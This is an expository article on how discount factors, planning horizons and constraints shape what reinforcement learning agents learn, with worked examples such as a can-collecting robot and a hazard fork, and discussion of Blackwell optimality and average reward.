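# Discounting, planning horizons and time consistency in reward design for sequential decision-making agents

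## Rewards, policies and the choices a designer makes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Whatever the agent cannot change at will is its environment. A designer specifies the reward, such as points in a game, parcels delivered or a penalty for a collision. Most tasks take many steps, and an action that earns a reward now can reduce later rewards, so the designer also has to decide how much later rewards count, how far ahead the agent plans and which limits it must respect. These choices can change what the agent learns to do even if the reward stays the same. They can also affect time consistency, the property that a plan which is best today is still best when the time comes to carry it out.

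### A robot with a battery

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe a battery-powered robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its *state* is the information it uses to choose an action, in this case whether its charge is high or low. Its *actions* are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, to return to base and recharge. The *reward* is one point for each can and −3 whenever the battery runs out and someone has to rescue the robot. A *policy* is a rule that specifies an action for each state, such as "search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low".

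A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, completely describes such a task by specifying the states, actions, rewards, and probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. "Markov" means those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, since the state has to include everything about the past that still matters for the future. If the robot's motor overheated after three searches in a row, the designer would have to include a count of recent searches in the state along with the charge level.

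The textbook uses letters for the robot's probabilities, but this example uses assumed numbers. A search brings in two cans on average, and waiting brings in half a can. A search on a high battery leaves it high nine times in ten and low otherwise. A search on a low battery has a one in four chance of draining it, in which case the robot collects nothing, loses 3 points and starts the next step fully charged after its rescue. Otherwise the charge stays low. Searching on a low battery therefore earns 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 points on average.

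The *return* is the sum of the rewards of a run, weighted by the discounting in force. In the usual case the designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward's weight by γ for each step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

With γ = 0.9, a can collected on the next step counts in full, and one collected ten steps after that counts for about 0.35 as much. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the run never ends. One point per step forever adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. This quantity is also called the agent's effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps that matter to it.

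At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent *myopic*. The word is also used more loosely for any agent that chooses by near-term reward and ignores later consequences. On a low battery, the strictly myopic robot searches, because searching is worth 0.75 points, compared with 0.5 for waiting and 0 for recharging. These values include the risk of needing a rescue on this step but not the benefit of having a full battery on the next.

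### Solving from the last step backwards

To find the best policy, one first works out how much each state is worth. The value V(s) of a state s is the expected return from that state onwards, provided the agent acts as well as possible. Values obey the *Bellman equation*:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The value of a state is the expected reward for the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state.

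Suppose the robot's shift ends after three steps and its designer adds up the points without discounting, so that γ = 1. On the last step, the robot should search whatever its charge, because no later rewards are at stake. Searching earns 2 points on a high battery or 0.75 on a low one. With two steps left, these numbers are the values of ending the current step with a high or low battery. Searching on a low battery earns 0.75 now and, on average, 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 1.06 afterwards, for a total of 1.81. Recharging earns nothing now and 2 afterwards, so it is the better choice. The same procedure then gives the values with three steps left.

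| Steps left, battery low | Search | Wait | Recharge | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 | Search |
| 2 | 1.81 | 1.25 | 2.00 | Recharge |
| 3 | 3.22 | 2.50 | 3.88 | Recharge |

Working backwards succeeds because the robot's prospects depend on its present state, not on how it got there. Every plan that reaches a low battery with two steps left faces the same options, so they need to be evaluated only once. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, stated this as the principle of optimality, which says that whatever the first state and decision of an optimal policy, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state that results. Otherwise, a better ending would raise the return of the whole plan, so the plan could not have been optimal.

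The backward method saves a lot of computation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) recounts Bellman's calculation for a ten-stage problem with ten possible settings at each stage. Checking every combination takes 10¹⁰ evaluations, or 2.77 million hours at one per second. The backward method replaces that single search over ten variables with ten searches over one variable each.

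The Bellman equation still applies to a task with no last step to work backward from. It gives one equation for each state, and for γ below 1 these simultaneous equations have exactly one solution. For the can-collecting robot at γ = 0.9, the best policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. The expected discounted return is then 18.35 from a high battery and 16.51 from a low one. A robot that always searches, as the myopic one does, gets only 14.28 from a low battery, also discounted at 0.9.

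Most real tasks are too large to solve exactly. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. Reinforcement learning programs therefore approximate a solution by estimating values from experience or adjusting the policy directly.

### What the designer adds to the reward function

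A reward function scores individual steps. The discount factor sets how much rewards at different steps count relative to one another, and sometimes it encodes part of the goal. In an exercise from Sutton and Barto, a robot in a maze earns +1 for escaping and nothing otherwise, and it shows no sign of improving. Without discounting, escaping after ten steps and escaping after ten thousand both score 1, so the robot has no incentive to hurry. At γ = 0.9, an escape on the tenth step is worth 0.39 and one on the fiftieth less than 0.01. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that discounting makes every wasted step act as a penalty. A designer could get much the same effect by giving a reward of −1 for each step in the maze.

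Discounting also shrinks later penalties. If an agent balancing a pole on a cart loses a point when the pole falls, a late fall reduces its return less than an early one. The designer wants this here, because it rewards keeping the pole up. Discounting is less suitable when the penalty represents damage that is equally bad whenever it happens.

The planning horizon is the number of steps the agent takes into account. A discount factor gradually reduces the weight of later rewards, whereas a horizon gives no weight to rewards beyond it. In the table above, a robot that plans one step ahead gambles when its battery is low, while one that plans two steps ahead recharges. The task may set the horizon, as when a shift ends, or the designer may shorten it to save computation. Either way, the agent has no reason to preserve anything that would be useful only after the horizon. The robot with the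 three-step shift searches on its last step even if its battery is low, because its objective doesn't include the charge left for the next shift.

Constraints limit behaviour more reliably than penalties do. The robot will risk the −3 penalty for a rescue if the cans are worth enough. If a search brings in ten cans instead of two, the best policy at γ = 0.9 is to search on a low battery as well, accepting a rescue one time in four. A rule that allows at most one rescue per hundred searches would hold however many cans a search brought in. An MDP with a limit of this kind on an expected quantity is called a constrained MDP.

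Economists make the same distinction between what is worth having and what the rules permit. In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) work through a two-period saving problem. A utility function gives the value of spending in each period, and a separate constraint limits spending to the bank balance plus income. They too solve the problem backward. The consumer spends everything that is left in the last period, so the only real decision is how much to spend in the first.

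### Three weights on the future

"The agent's discount factor" can mean any of three things, which may differ: the γ in the training algorithm, the weight the designer actually gives to later outcomes, or the patience the trained agent shows in its choices.

The gap between the training γ and the designer's preference is easy to find in published work. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, describes it for the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games long used to test agents. The agents learn from discounted rewards, but researchers report the undiscounted total for each game. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) notes the same kind of mismatch in simulated robot control, where γ is usually 0.99. A reward 300 steps away then has a weight of about 0.05 in training but 1 in an undiscounted score. Since the best policy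 depends on γ, agents trained with different factors need to be evaluated with the same one to be compared. Castro asks researchers to report both the training and the evaluation factor, and to use the same evaluation factor for all the algorithms they compare.

Designers often train with a discount factor that differs from the one in their actual objective because the agent learns better with it. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists tuning the discount factor as one way to train on an objective that differs from the actual one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent learned to adjust the settings of a search algorithm. With two of the reward functions, higher discount factors improved the policy, especially on the larger problems, but made learning less stable. With another reward function,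 the default of 0.99 gave the most effective learning.

A γ in a configuration file is weak evidence of what the designer wants. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Methods in Character Animation* (2022) explains that γ can be part of the task, in which case the discounted sum is the real goal, or part of the learning method, in which case the real goal is the total reward and discounting is only a training aid. The survey connects this difference to value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. An owner who cares about the total number of cans collected in a year but trains the robot at γ = 0.9 for stability has given it a different goal from their own, and should at least check whether the resulting policy suits both.

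Rawat explains that economists treat the discount factor, γ, as a fact about a person and try to recover it from observed choices, whereas in reinforcement learning it is often a setting that the user tunes. In one of Rawat's examples, a maintenance manager can keep a bus engine or replace it. A low-mileage engine yields 1 per period and has an even chance of becoming a high-mileage one, which yields 0.2 per period for as long as the manager keeps it. Replacement costs 0.5 and restores low mileage. At γ = 0.9, the manager should replace the worn engine. Solving the same model for other values of γ shows that keeping the worn engine is better below about 0.61. An observer who sees the manager replace it therefore learns only that γ is above about 0.61. Even that inference depends on knowing how the manager values the payoffs, because a less patient manager who overrated new engines would also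 replace it.

The same difficulty arises with a trained agent. A trained policy maps states to actions, and γ need not appear in it. Training seldom reaches the optimum, so an agent trained at γ = 0.99 may act as though it were less patient. An agent can also seem more patient than it is. A strictly myopic robot that earns a one-point bonus for docking on a low battery will recharge as reliably as a patient one, and only a test without the bonus would tell them apart.

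### Where the subject comes from

The formula for the discounted return is older than reinforcement learning. Economists usually trace it to Paul Samuelson's "A Note on Measurement of Utility" (1937), which gave them the discounted utility model. In this model, a person weights the satisfaction of each future period by its delay and maximises the sum. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson mainly wanted to measure utility, and that his treatment of choice over time came out of that work almost incidentally.

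Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who chooses the best way to spread consumption over the coming years, and is free to reconsider later, will keep to the plan. He found that the person will generally abandon it, even if everything turns out as expected, because of discounting by delay. Champagne on a birthday next September may carry extra weight because it is a birthday, and that extra weight stays the same as the date approaches. Any weight it loses for being months away shrinks over time, however, which can change how much one date matters relative to another. Strotz found that a constant discount rate avoids the problem.

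Bellman developed dynamic programming, the method of solving backwards, in the same decade. Research on learning by trial and error began separately in the psychology of animal behaviour. The two lines of research fully joined only in 1989, when Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning, a method that learns the values of actions from experience. A constant discount factor γ remains the normal choice in reinforcement learning, as Benthall and Lujan observe, while economists have built many models in which it varies with time or circumstances.

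## How the discount factor decides which policy is best

Small changes to the discount factor γ have large effects when γ is near 1. A policy that is best at one value of γ can stop being best at a higher value and become best again at an even higher one.

### How far ahead a given γ reaches

The effective horizon is the sum of the weights on successive rewards, S = 1 + γ + γ² + ⋯. Multiplying every term by γ gives the same series without the initial 1, so γS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1−γ). Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, also interpret 1−γ as the chance that the run ends after each step. If rewards count in full until the run ends, their expected total equals the discounted return, and the run lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average.

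The half-life h is the delay that halves a reward's weight. Solving γʰ = ½ gives h = ln 2 / ln(1/γ), which is about 0.69 times the effective horizon when γ is near 1.

| γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Steps that hold 99% of the weight | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 44 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 | 0.90 |

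Rewards beyond the effective horizon still carry a little over a third of the total weight at each of these values. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 increases it by less than 1% but makes the effective horizon ten times as long.

### A fork where more patience can make the choice worse

It is natural to assume that a higher γ makes an agent more prudent. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, give a small counterexample, which they call the hazard fork. The left branch pays 10 at once. The right branch pays nothing at first, then 50, and then takes 50 away. The left branch is worth 10 at every γ, and the right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ². The agent goes right when

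50γ − 50γ² > 10, that is, when γ² − γ + 0.2 < 0.

The two sides are equal at γ = (1 ± √0.2)/2, so the agent takes the right branch for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72.

| γ | Left branch | Right branch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.5 | Left |
| 0.3 | 10 | 10.5 | Right |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | Right |
| 0.7 | 10 | 10.5 | Right |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | Left |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0.0 | Left |

Without discounting, the left branch is better, by 10 points to 0. An agent at γ = 0.1 goes left because it gives the 50 points little weight. At γ = 0.9 it goes left because the loss counts for nearly as much as the gain, 40.5 against 45. At γ = 0.5 it goes right because it gives substantial weight to the gain but only half as much to the loss one step later. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the choice worse, so a designer who sees an agent choose cautiously at a low γ can't assume that it will still do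 so after a moderate increase.

The dangerous range widens if the loss comes later. Suppose the right branch takes the 50 points away twenty steps after the choice instead of two. The agent then goes right for γ between about 0.2 and 0.988. It needs an effective horizon of about 85 steps to avoid a loss twenty steps away.

Samiei and colleagues also describe a fork where raising the discount factor has the expected effect. One branch pays 10 immediately, and the other leads to a jackpot with a discounted value of 200γ⁴. The agent takes the immediate reward when γ is below about 0.47 and the jackpot at every higher value. The hazard fork differs in that it offers a gain followed by a loss.

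Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) proved in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that more complicated reward sequences can make the best action switch any number of times as γ changes. In their example, one action pays 1 and ends the run, while the other starts a fixed sequence of rewards. The value of that sequence is a polynomial in γ, and one can choose the rewards so that it crosses 1 at any desired values of γ. For example, rewards of about 0.90, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60 make the best action change at γ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

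In any one finite MDP, however, the optimal policy switches only finitely many times as γ varies. The value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies either coincide everywhere or cross finitely many times. As *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes, the range of γ from 0 to 1 therefore splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy.

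### Which γ works best in experiments

Samiei and colleagues looked for the best γ in small grid worlds, using a learning method that stores a separate value estimate for each state and action. They tried ten discount factors. Nine had effective horizons that doubled from 2 to 512 steps, and the tenth was γ = 1. In a foraging task, the agent had to collect 40 one-point rewards from two clusters. When the rewards were close together, γ = 0.938 (an effective horizon of 16 steps) did best. When they were more spread out, γ = 0.969 (32 steps) did best. The best γ was also larger when there were fewer rewards to find.

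The best value of γ also varied by task. When the agent had to reach a distant goal while avoiding lava, effective horizons from 32 to 512 steps all worked well. In a four-room world with a large reward that disappeared after a time limit, 128 steps worked best. γ affects these scores in two ways, by changing which policy is optimal and how easily the agent learns it. For instance, a shorter horizon can help when data are scarce.

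To avoid choosing one γ by hand, Samiei and colleagues had the agent learn a set of value estimates for each of several discount factors. A small neural network, the gate, mixes the estimates with weights that depend on the state, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest mixed value. They trained the gate to reduce the prediction error of the mixed estimate, calculated without discounting. The designer therefore still chooses an objective, the undiscounted total, and the separate discount factors are only a means of reaching it.

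In each of ten runs, the agent faced the three tasks in sequence, for 4,000 episodes each. Its returns stayed between 36 and 40 out of a possible 40, about as good as the best agents with a single γ. In the four-room task, the agent learned to collect the large reward in every run, although in some runs it missed the small ones. The gate put most weight on discount factors that did well in that task in only four runs, and favoured worse ones in five, so the high returns are not good evidence that it finds the right γ. The experimenters also reset the exploration and learning rates at each change of task, so the agent did not have to detect the change itself.

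### Policies that stay best as γ approaches 1

When a task has no natural value of γ, a designer can look for a policy that is best for every γ close enough to 1. Such a policy is called *Blackwell-optimal*, after David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has one. It exists because the range of γ splits into finitely many segments, each with a policy that is best throughout it, and any policy that is best throughout the last segment, which ends at 1, is Blackwell-optimal.

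For the can-collecting robot from the previous section, recharging on a low battery is better than searching when 2γ > 1 + 0.1γ, or when γ is above about 0.53. The policy of searching on a high battery and recharging on a low one is therefore Blackwell-optimal, and an effective horizon of just over two steps is enough to find it.

In the classical definition, each Blackwell-optimal policy has a threshold, the value of γ from which it remains optimal all the way to 1. It seems to follow that solving the problem at any γ above the threshold will produce a Blackwell-optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that it may not, with a single choice among three actions:

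- Action A pays 1 immediately.
- Action B leads to delayed rewards worth 6γ − 8γ².
- Action C leads to delayed rewards worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ².

Action B is best for γ between ¼ and ½. Above ½, A is always optimal, so its threshold is ½, but it is not always the only optimal policy. The value of C peaks at 1 when γ = ¾, where it ties with A. A program that solves the problem at γ = ¾ may therefore return C, even though ¾ is above A's threshold and C is worse than A at every higher γ.

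Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore define the *Blackwell discount factor* as the lowest value above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. In their example it is ¾. With exact calculation the problem is narrow. Two policies that tie over a whole range of γ have the same value at every γ, so ties like the one between A and C can occur only at isolated points. But learning algorithms are approximate, and the values of A and C differ by less than half a percent for γ from 0.7 to 0.8.

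A designer may know that the Blackwell discount factor exists without knowing its value. Grand-Clément and Petrik derived a general upper bound from the number of states, the size of the rewards and the common denominator of the probabilities. For the can-collecting robot, whose Blackwell discount factor is 0.53, this bound is 1 − 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives a much tighter bound of about 0.9995 for the same robot. This corresponds to an effective horizon of about 1,900 steps, which is usable but still far longer than the robot needs.

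Some problems require a very long horizon. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one in which an agent can either stay where it is and earn nothing, or take a point and risk moving down a chain of states. Suppose a coin flip decides each move, with heads taking the agent one state further and tails returning it to the start. In the last state, the agent loses one point per step forever. With 21 states, the agent reaches the last one only after 20 heads in a row. This will eventually happen if it keeps taking the point, so the Blackwell-optimal policy is to refuse. Yet taking the point remains optimal for any agent with an effective horizon below about a million steps. In such problems, the required horizon grows exponentially with the number of states.

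Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* that raising the discount factor γ may not help if the agent can go round in circles. In their example, moving from the first state to the second costs 1. From there the agent can pay 1 to finish, or go back and receive a reward equal to γ. Without discounting, each circuit loses 1 − γ, so circling forever loses without limit. With discounting, circling from the second state is worth 0 and finishing is worth −1, so the agent circles however close γ is to 1. The example depends on the reward rising with γ. If the reward for going back is fixed at 0.9, the agent finishes at any γ above about 0.966, as expected from Blackwell's theorem.

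*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that for a finite set of tasks that all end within a limited time, one γ below 1 can be high enough for every task. Finding it usually takes trial and error. On a grid navigation task, Dewanto and Gallagher found a critical value of about 0.83. Lower values led to worse policies, and higher ones slowed learning. The critical value changed with the number of states and the size of the rewards, so a value tuned on a small version of a task may be too low for the full one.

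### Whether discounting gives a continuing task a goal

A *continuing task* is one that never ends or resets, such as controlling the temperature of a building. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that the usual form of discounting does not define a goal for such a task once the agent uses *function approximation*. This means representing the policy with a limited number of adjustable parameters, as a neural network does, instead of storing a separate choice for every state. Their argument has five steps:

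1. An optimisation problem needs a set of candidates and a function that gives each candidate a single score.
2. The usual definition of discounted optimality gives no single score. It calls a policy optimal if its discounted return is at least as high as every other policy's from every state.
3. This definition leaves some pairs of policies unranked, because each policy may do better from some of the states.
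4. If the agent can represent every possible policy, the gaps don't matter, because some policy is best from all states at once. With function approximation, the agent usually can't represent that policy.
5. Among the policies that it can represent, there is then generally none that is best from every state, so "the best representable policy" has no meaning.

A made-up example shows the problem. A robot moves back and forth between two floors, one move per step, and chooses the left or right door on each. Downstairs, the left door pays 1 and the right door nothing. Upstairs, the left door pays nothing and the right door 1.05. The ideal policy uses a different door on each floor, but this robot's controller can't tell the floors apart, so it has to follow the same rule on both. At γ = 0.9 the values are:

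| Rule | Value from downstairs | Value from upstairs | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0.500 |
| Always right | 4.97 | 5.53 | 0.525 |

Always going left is better from downstairs, and always going right is better from upstairs. Choosing a door at random gives values in between, so no available rule is best from both floors.

The designer can supply the missing single number by specifying where the agent starts. If the robot starts downstairs, each rule's score is its value from there, and always going left scores highest. With several possible starting states, the score is the average value over them, weighted by their probabilities. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019) adds that an algorithm that follows the true gradient of this score, adjusting the policy in the direction that raises the score fastest, has standard convergence guarantees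 under the usual technical conditions. The title of Naik and colleagues' paper is therefore too strong if it is meant to cover every form of discounting.

Naik and colleagues consider this reply and object that the score gives too much weight to the early part of a long life, and that the agent may never return to the states where it started. In the example, the robot that starts downstairs gives up 0.025 points per step forever for a slightly better beginning. The best policy now also depends on the starting state, so the designer has to choose starting states that represent the agent's later life.

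The start-state score is also hard to optimise with its true gradient, which multiplies the contribution of step t by γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, step 1,000 has a weight of about 0.00004, so the agent learns almost nothing from it. The usual algorithms leave this factor out. According to *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022), the resulting update is not the gradient of any objective and is better understood as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) suggests that this is because the shortened formula does not properly account for how changing the policy changes the states the agent visits. A designer who uses the start-state score to justify discounting should therefore check that the training code maximises it.

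The other natural fix is to weight each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. The robot spends half its time on each floor, so always going left scores (5.26 + 4.74)/2 = 5.00 and always going right scores 5.25. These scores are the average rewards in the last column of the table, multiplied by the effective horizon of 10. Because the same relation holds for every γ, γ doesn't affect which policy is best under this weighting, and the objective is equivalent to average reward. Naik and colleagues are therefore right on the narrower point. A designer who wants discounting to affect the goal of a continuing task under function approximation has to specify which states matter, and the most representative choice makes discounting irrelevant.

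### Average reward and what it ignores

The *average reward* of a policy, also called its gain, is the undiscounted total reward over T steps divided by T, as T grows without limit. For the can-collecting robot, recharging on a low battery earns 1.82 points per step in the long run, and always searching earns 1.64.

Whether an ordinary discounted algorithm maximises average reward depends on γ. Q-learning, for example, picks the action with the highest discounted value in each state, and γ affects which action that is. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that repeatedly chooses between an immediate reward of 1 and a delayed reward of 2. If both routes take five steps and the larger reward arrives on the fifth, choosing the delayed reward doubles the average from 0.2 to 0.4 per step. A discounted agent chooses it only if 2γ⁴ > 1, which requires γ above about 0.84.

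Boone (2023), in *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?*, worked out how high γ has to be in general. In a simple case, one route gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and another gives 0.99 per step plus a single bonus of 5. The first route has the higher average reward, but it takes 500 steps to make up for the bonus. A discounted agent chooses it only if the agent's effective horizon is longer than 500 steps, which means γ is above 0.998. In Boone's general bound, the required horizon likewise grows as the difference in average reward gets smaller and as the temporary gains or losses get larger.

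Average reward ignores those temporary gains and losses. A robot that spends its first month breaking furniture and then works perfectly has the same average reward as one that works perfectly from the start. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) describes a two-state environment in which every policy averages −1 per step, so average reward can't distinguish between them. Discounting favors the better policy, but only for γ above 10/11. If γ is too close to 1, rounding errors can hide the difference.

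Stricter criteria break ties among the policies with the highest average reward. *Bias optimality* compares them by how much they earn along the way, above or below that average. Further criteria break any remaining ties, and Blackwell optimality is the strictest. Every Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest average reward, but a policy with the highest average need not be Blackwell-optimal.

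For the same reason, average reward cannot rank policies for a task that ends, unless the designer changes the model. Once the task is over the agent earns nothing, so every policy averages zero in the long run. Dewanto and Gallagher suggest adding a reset that sends the agent back to the start, so that the average covers many attempts. This changes the goal slightly, because reward per step favours shorter attempts even when a longer one would earn more in total.

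Learning to maximise average reward also depends on the structure of the environment. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) repeat the case against discounting in continuing tasks and report better results with average reward on their benchmarks. They note that average-reward methods typically require that the agent can get from any state to any other. Their own method relaxes this slightly by also allowing states that the agent is bound to leave for good under every policy. An environment where a robot can fall down a stairwell and never get out meets neither condition, so the guarantees for average-reward learning do not cover tasks in which one early mistake can do permanent damage.

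## Reasons for discounting future reward

Designers have four main reasons for setting the discount factor γ below 1. They may value earlier rewards more, expect the process to stop at some point, need the calculations to converge, or have too little data to plan far ahead. Convergence and a shortage of data are unrelated to the designer's goal, so a γ chosen for either reason may not fit that goal.

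### Preferring earlier rewards

A designer may simply want rewards sooner. That alone doesn't explain why a reward's weight should fall by the same factor at every step. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, looked for an explanation in simpler properties of preferences. He considered consumption programs, which are endless sequences of what a person or society consumes in each period. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give a cleaner version of his result, with two main conditions:

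- **Stationarity.** If two programs start with the same consumption, dropping that first period and moving everything else one period earlier doesn't change which program is better.
- **Initial-tradeoff independence.** The way a person trades consumption today against consumption tomorrow doesn't depend on what comes later.

Under technical conditions such as continuity, preferences meet both requirements exactly when the person ranks programs by u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …, where u is the satisfaction from one period's consumption and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Stationarity keeps γ the same at every delay. In an example from HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31 days.

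Koopmans derived impatience from his other conditions, including sensitivity, which means that a change in the first period alone can make a program better or worse. Suppose an agent can give up 1,000 points now to gain 0.001 points on every later step, forever. Without discounting, the total gain overtakes the loss after a million steps, and would eventually overtake any finite loss. At γ = 0.99, the total gain is worth only about 0.1 points, so the agent refuses. According to the HET page, this creates an ethical dilemma, because a planner who doesn't discount could ruin one generation for tiny permanent gains, while one who does could excuse environmental damage that arrives in the distant future.

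This argument for impatience applies only when the future is endless. In a task that ends after 100 steps, the undiscounted total is finite and every step's reward affects it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives conditions under which rational preferences over histories of observations and actions call for no discounting. Stationarity may also fail to describe people's preferences. Bleichrodt and colleagues call it the most critical empirical condition in the model, and observed violations led economists to develop alternatives. A designer who accepts every axiom must still choose the value of γ.

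### Axioms that let the discount vary

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asked what rational preferences imply for an agent that acts in an uncertain environment. The preferences are over *prospects*, each consisting of a starting state and a policy to follow from there, and over lotteries between prospects. There are seven axioms:

1. **Asymmetry.** If A is better than B, then B is not better than A.
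2. **Negative transitivity.** If A is not better than B, and B is not better than C, then A is not better than C.
3. **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same chance of C leaves their order unchanged.
4. **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is better than B and another is worse.
5. **Irrelevance of unrealizable actions.** Two policies that produce the same process from a state are equally good there.
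6. **Dynamic consistency.** The agent ranks two ways of continuing in the same order before an action and just after it.
7. **Horizon continuity.** Following a policy for n steps and then switching to another has a utility that approaches that of never switching, as n grows.

From these axioms Pitis derived a generalised Bellman equation:

U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)]

Here U is the utility of taking action a in state s and then following policy Π, and Γ(s, a) is a discount factor that may differ for every state and action.

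The derivation relies mainly on dynamic consistency. Axioms 1–4 are the standard ones for expected utility, and they fix a utility scale up to its zero point and unit. Dynamic consistency requires that, for a given state and action, the utility before the action and the expected utility after it rank all continuations identically. The first must therefore equal a constant (the reward) plus a positive multiple (the discount factor) of the second. Because the argument treats each state and action separately, the discount factor can differ between them. Koopmans gets a single γ because his independence condition rules out this kind of interaction between periods.

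Some values of the discount factor Γ may exceed 1, because horizon continuity only requires discounting in the long run. Epstein (1983) extended stationarity to uncertain consumption and derived a similar equation, but with a factor of at most 1. Pitis attributes this limit to the assumption that utility stays bounded over arbitrary sequences, including ones that could never occur.

Pitis's Cliff Example shows what a fixed γ can't represent. An agent walks forever along a low, middle or high path, and can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The table compares the utilities that Pitis assigns with the values from a fixed-γ model fitted to the best policy.

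| Plan | Assigned utility | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay low | 100 | 100 |
| Start in the middle, jump down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Start in the middle, jump down after one step | 70 | 70 |
| Start high, jump down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| Start high, wait one step, then jump down twice | 60 | 60 |
| Stay high | 50 | −30 |
| Stay in the middle | 0 | −20 |

The fitted model wrongly values staying in the middle above staying high, by exactly 10 for every γ. The supplement to *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* gives discount factors that reproduce every assigned utility: 0.5 for staying high, 0.875 for staying in the middle and 0.9 for everything else.

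A fixed γ can still give the correct optimal policy. Pitis proved that, for any γ below 1, some reward function makes the optimal policy and its values match the true utilities. But the designer would need to know those utilities to write that reward function, and the model may still misrank suboptimal policies, which matters because trained agents seldom reach the optimum. Varying the discount also has practical drawbacks. Pitis acknowledges that people have no obvious way to express preferences over abstract prospects, and that Γ depends on the length of a time step.

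### A chance that the process ends

Another reason to discount comes from Dewanto and Gallagher, who interpret 1−γ as a constant probability that the process ends after each step. The probability that it is still running after t steps is then γᵗ, so even a designer who values rewards equally whenever they arrive should weight a reward at that point by γᵗ.

The same reasoning applies to a change in γ. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) shows that planning with a lower discount factor γₚ instead of γ is equivalent to adding a chance of 1 − γₚ/γ that the episode ends at each step. Lowering the factor from 0.99 to 0.9 adds a chance of about 9%.

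This reading assumes that the agent can't affect the hazard, which is often false. Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route that earns 2 points per step or a slow one that earns 1. Its chance of breaking down for good at each step is 5% on the fast route and 1% on the slow one. Earlier robots all took the fast route and lasted 20 steps on average, so the designer sets γ = 0.95 for both routes.

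| Calculation | Fast route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| Actual breakdown risks, γ = 1 | 40 | 100 |
| No breakdowns in the model, γ = 0.95 | 40 | 20 |
| Actual breakdown risks, γ = 0.95 | 20.5 | 16.8 |

The slow route yields more reward in total, but the robot takes the fast one at γ = 0.95. If the model leaves out breakdowns, no fixed γ above 0 can correct this, because the fast route always gives more reward per step. The designer could use a discount factor of 0.95 on the fast route and 0.99 on the slow one, which Pitis's equation allows, or include breakdowns explicitly in the model and set γ to 1. Including breakdowns while keeping γ = 0.95 counts the hazard twice, and in this example the robot again chooses the wrong route.

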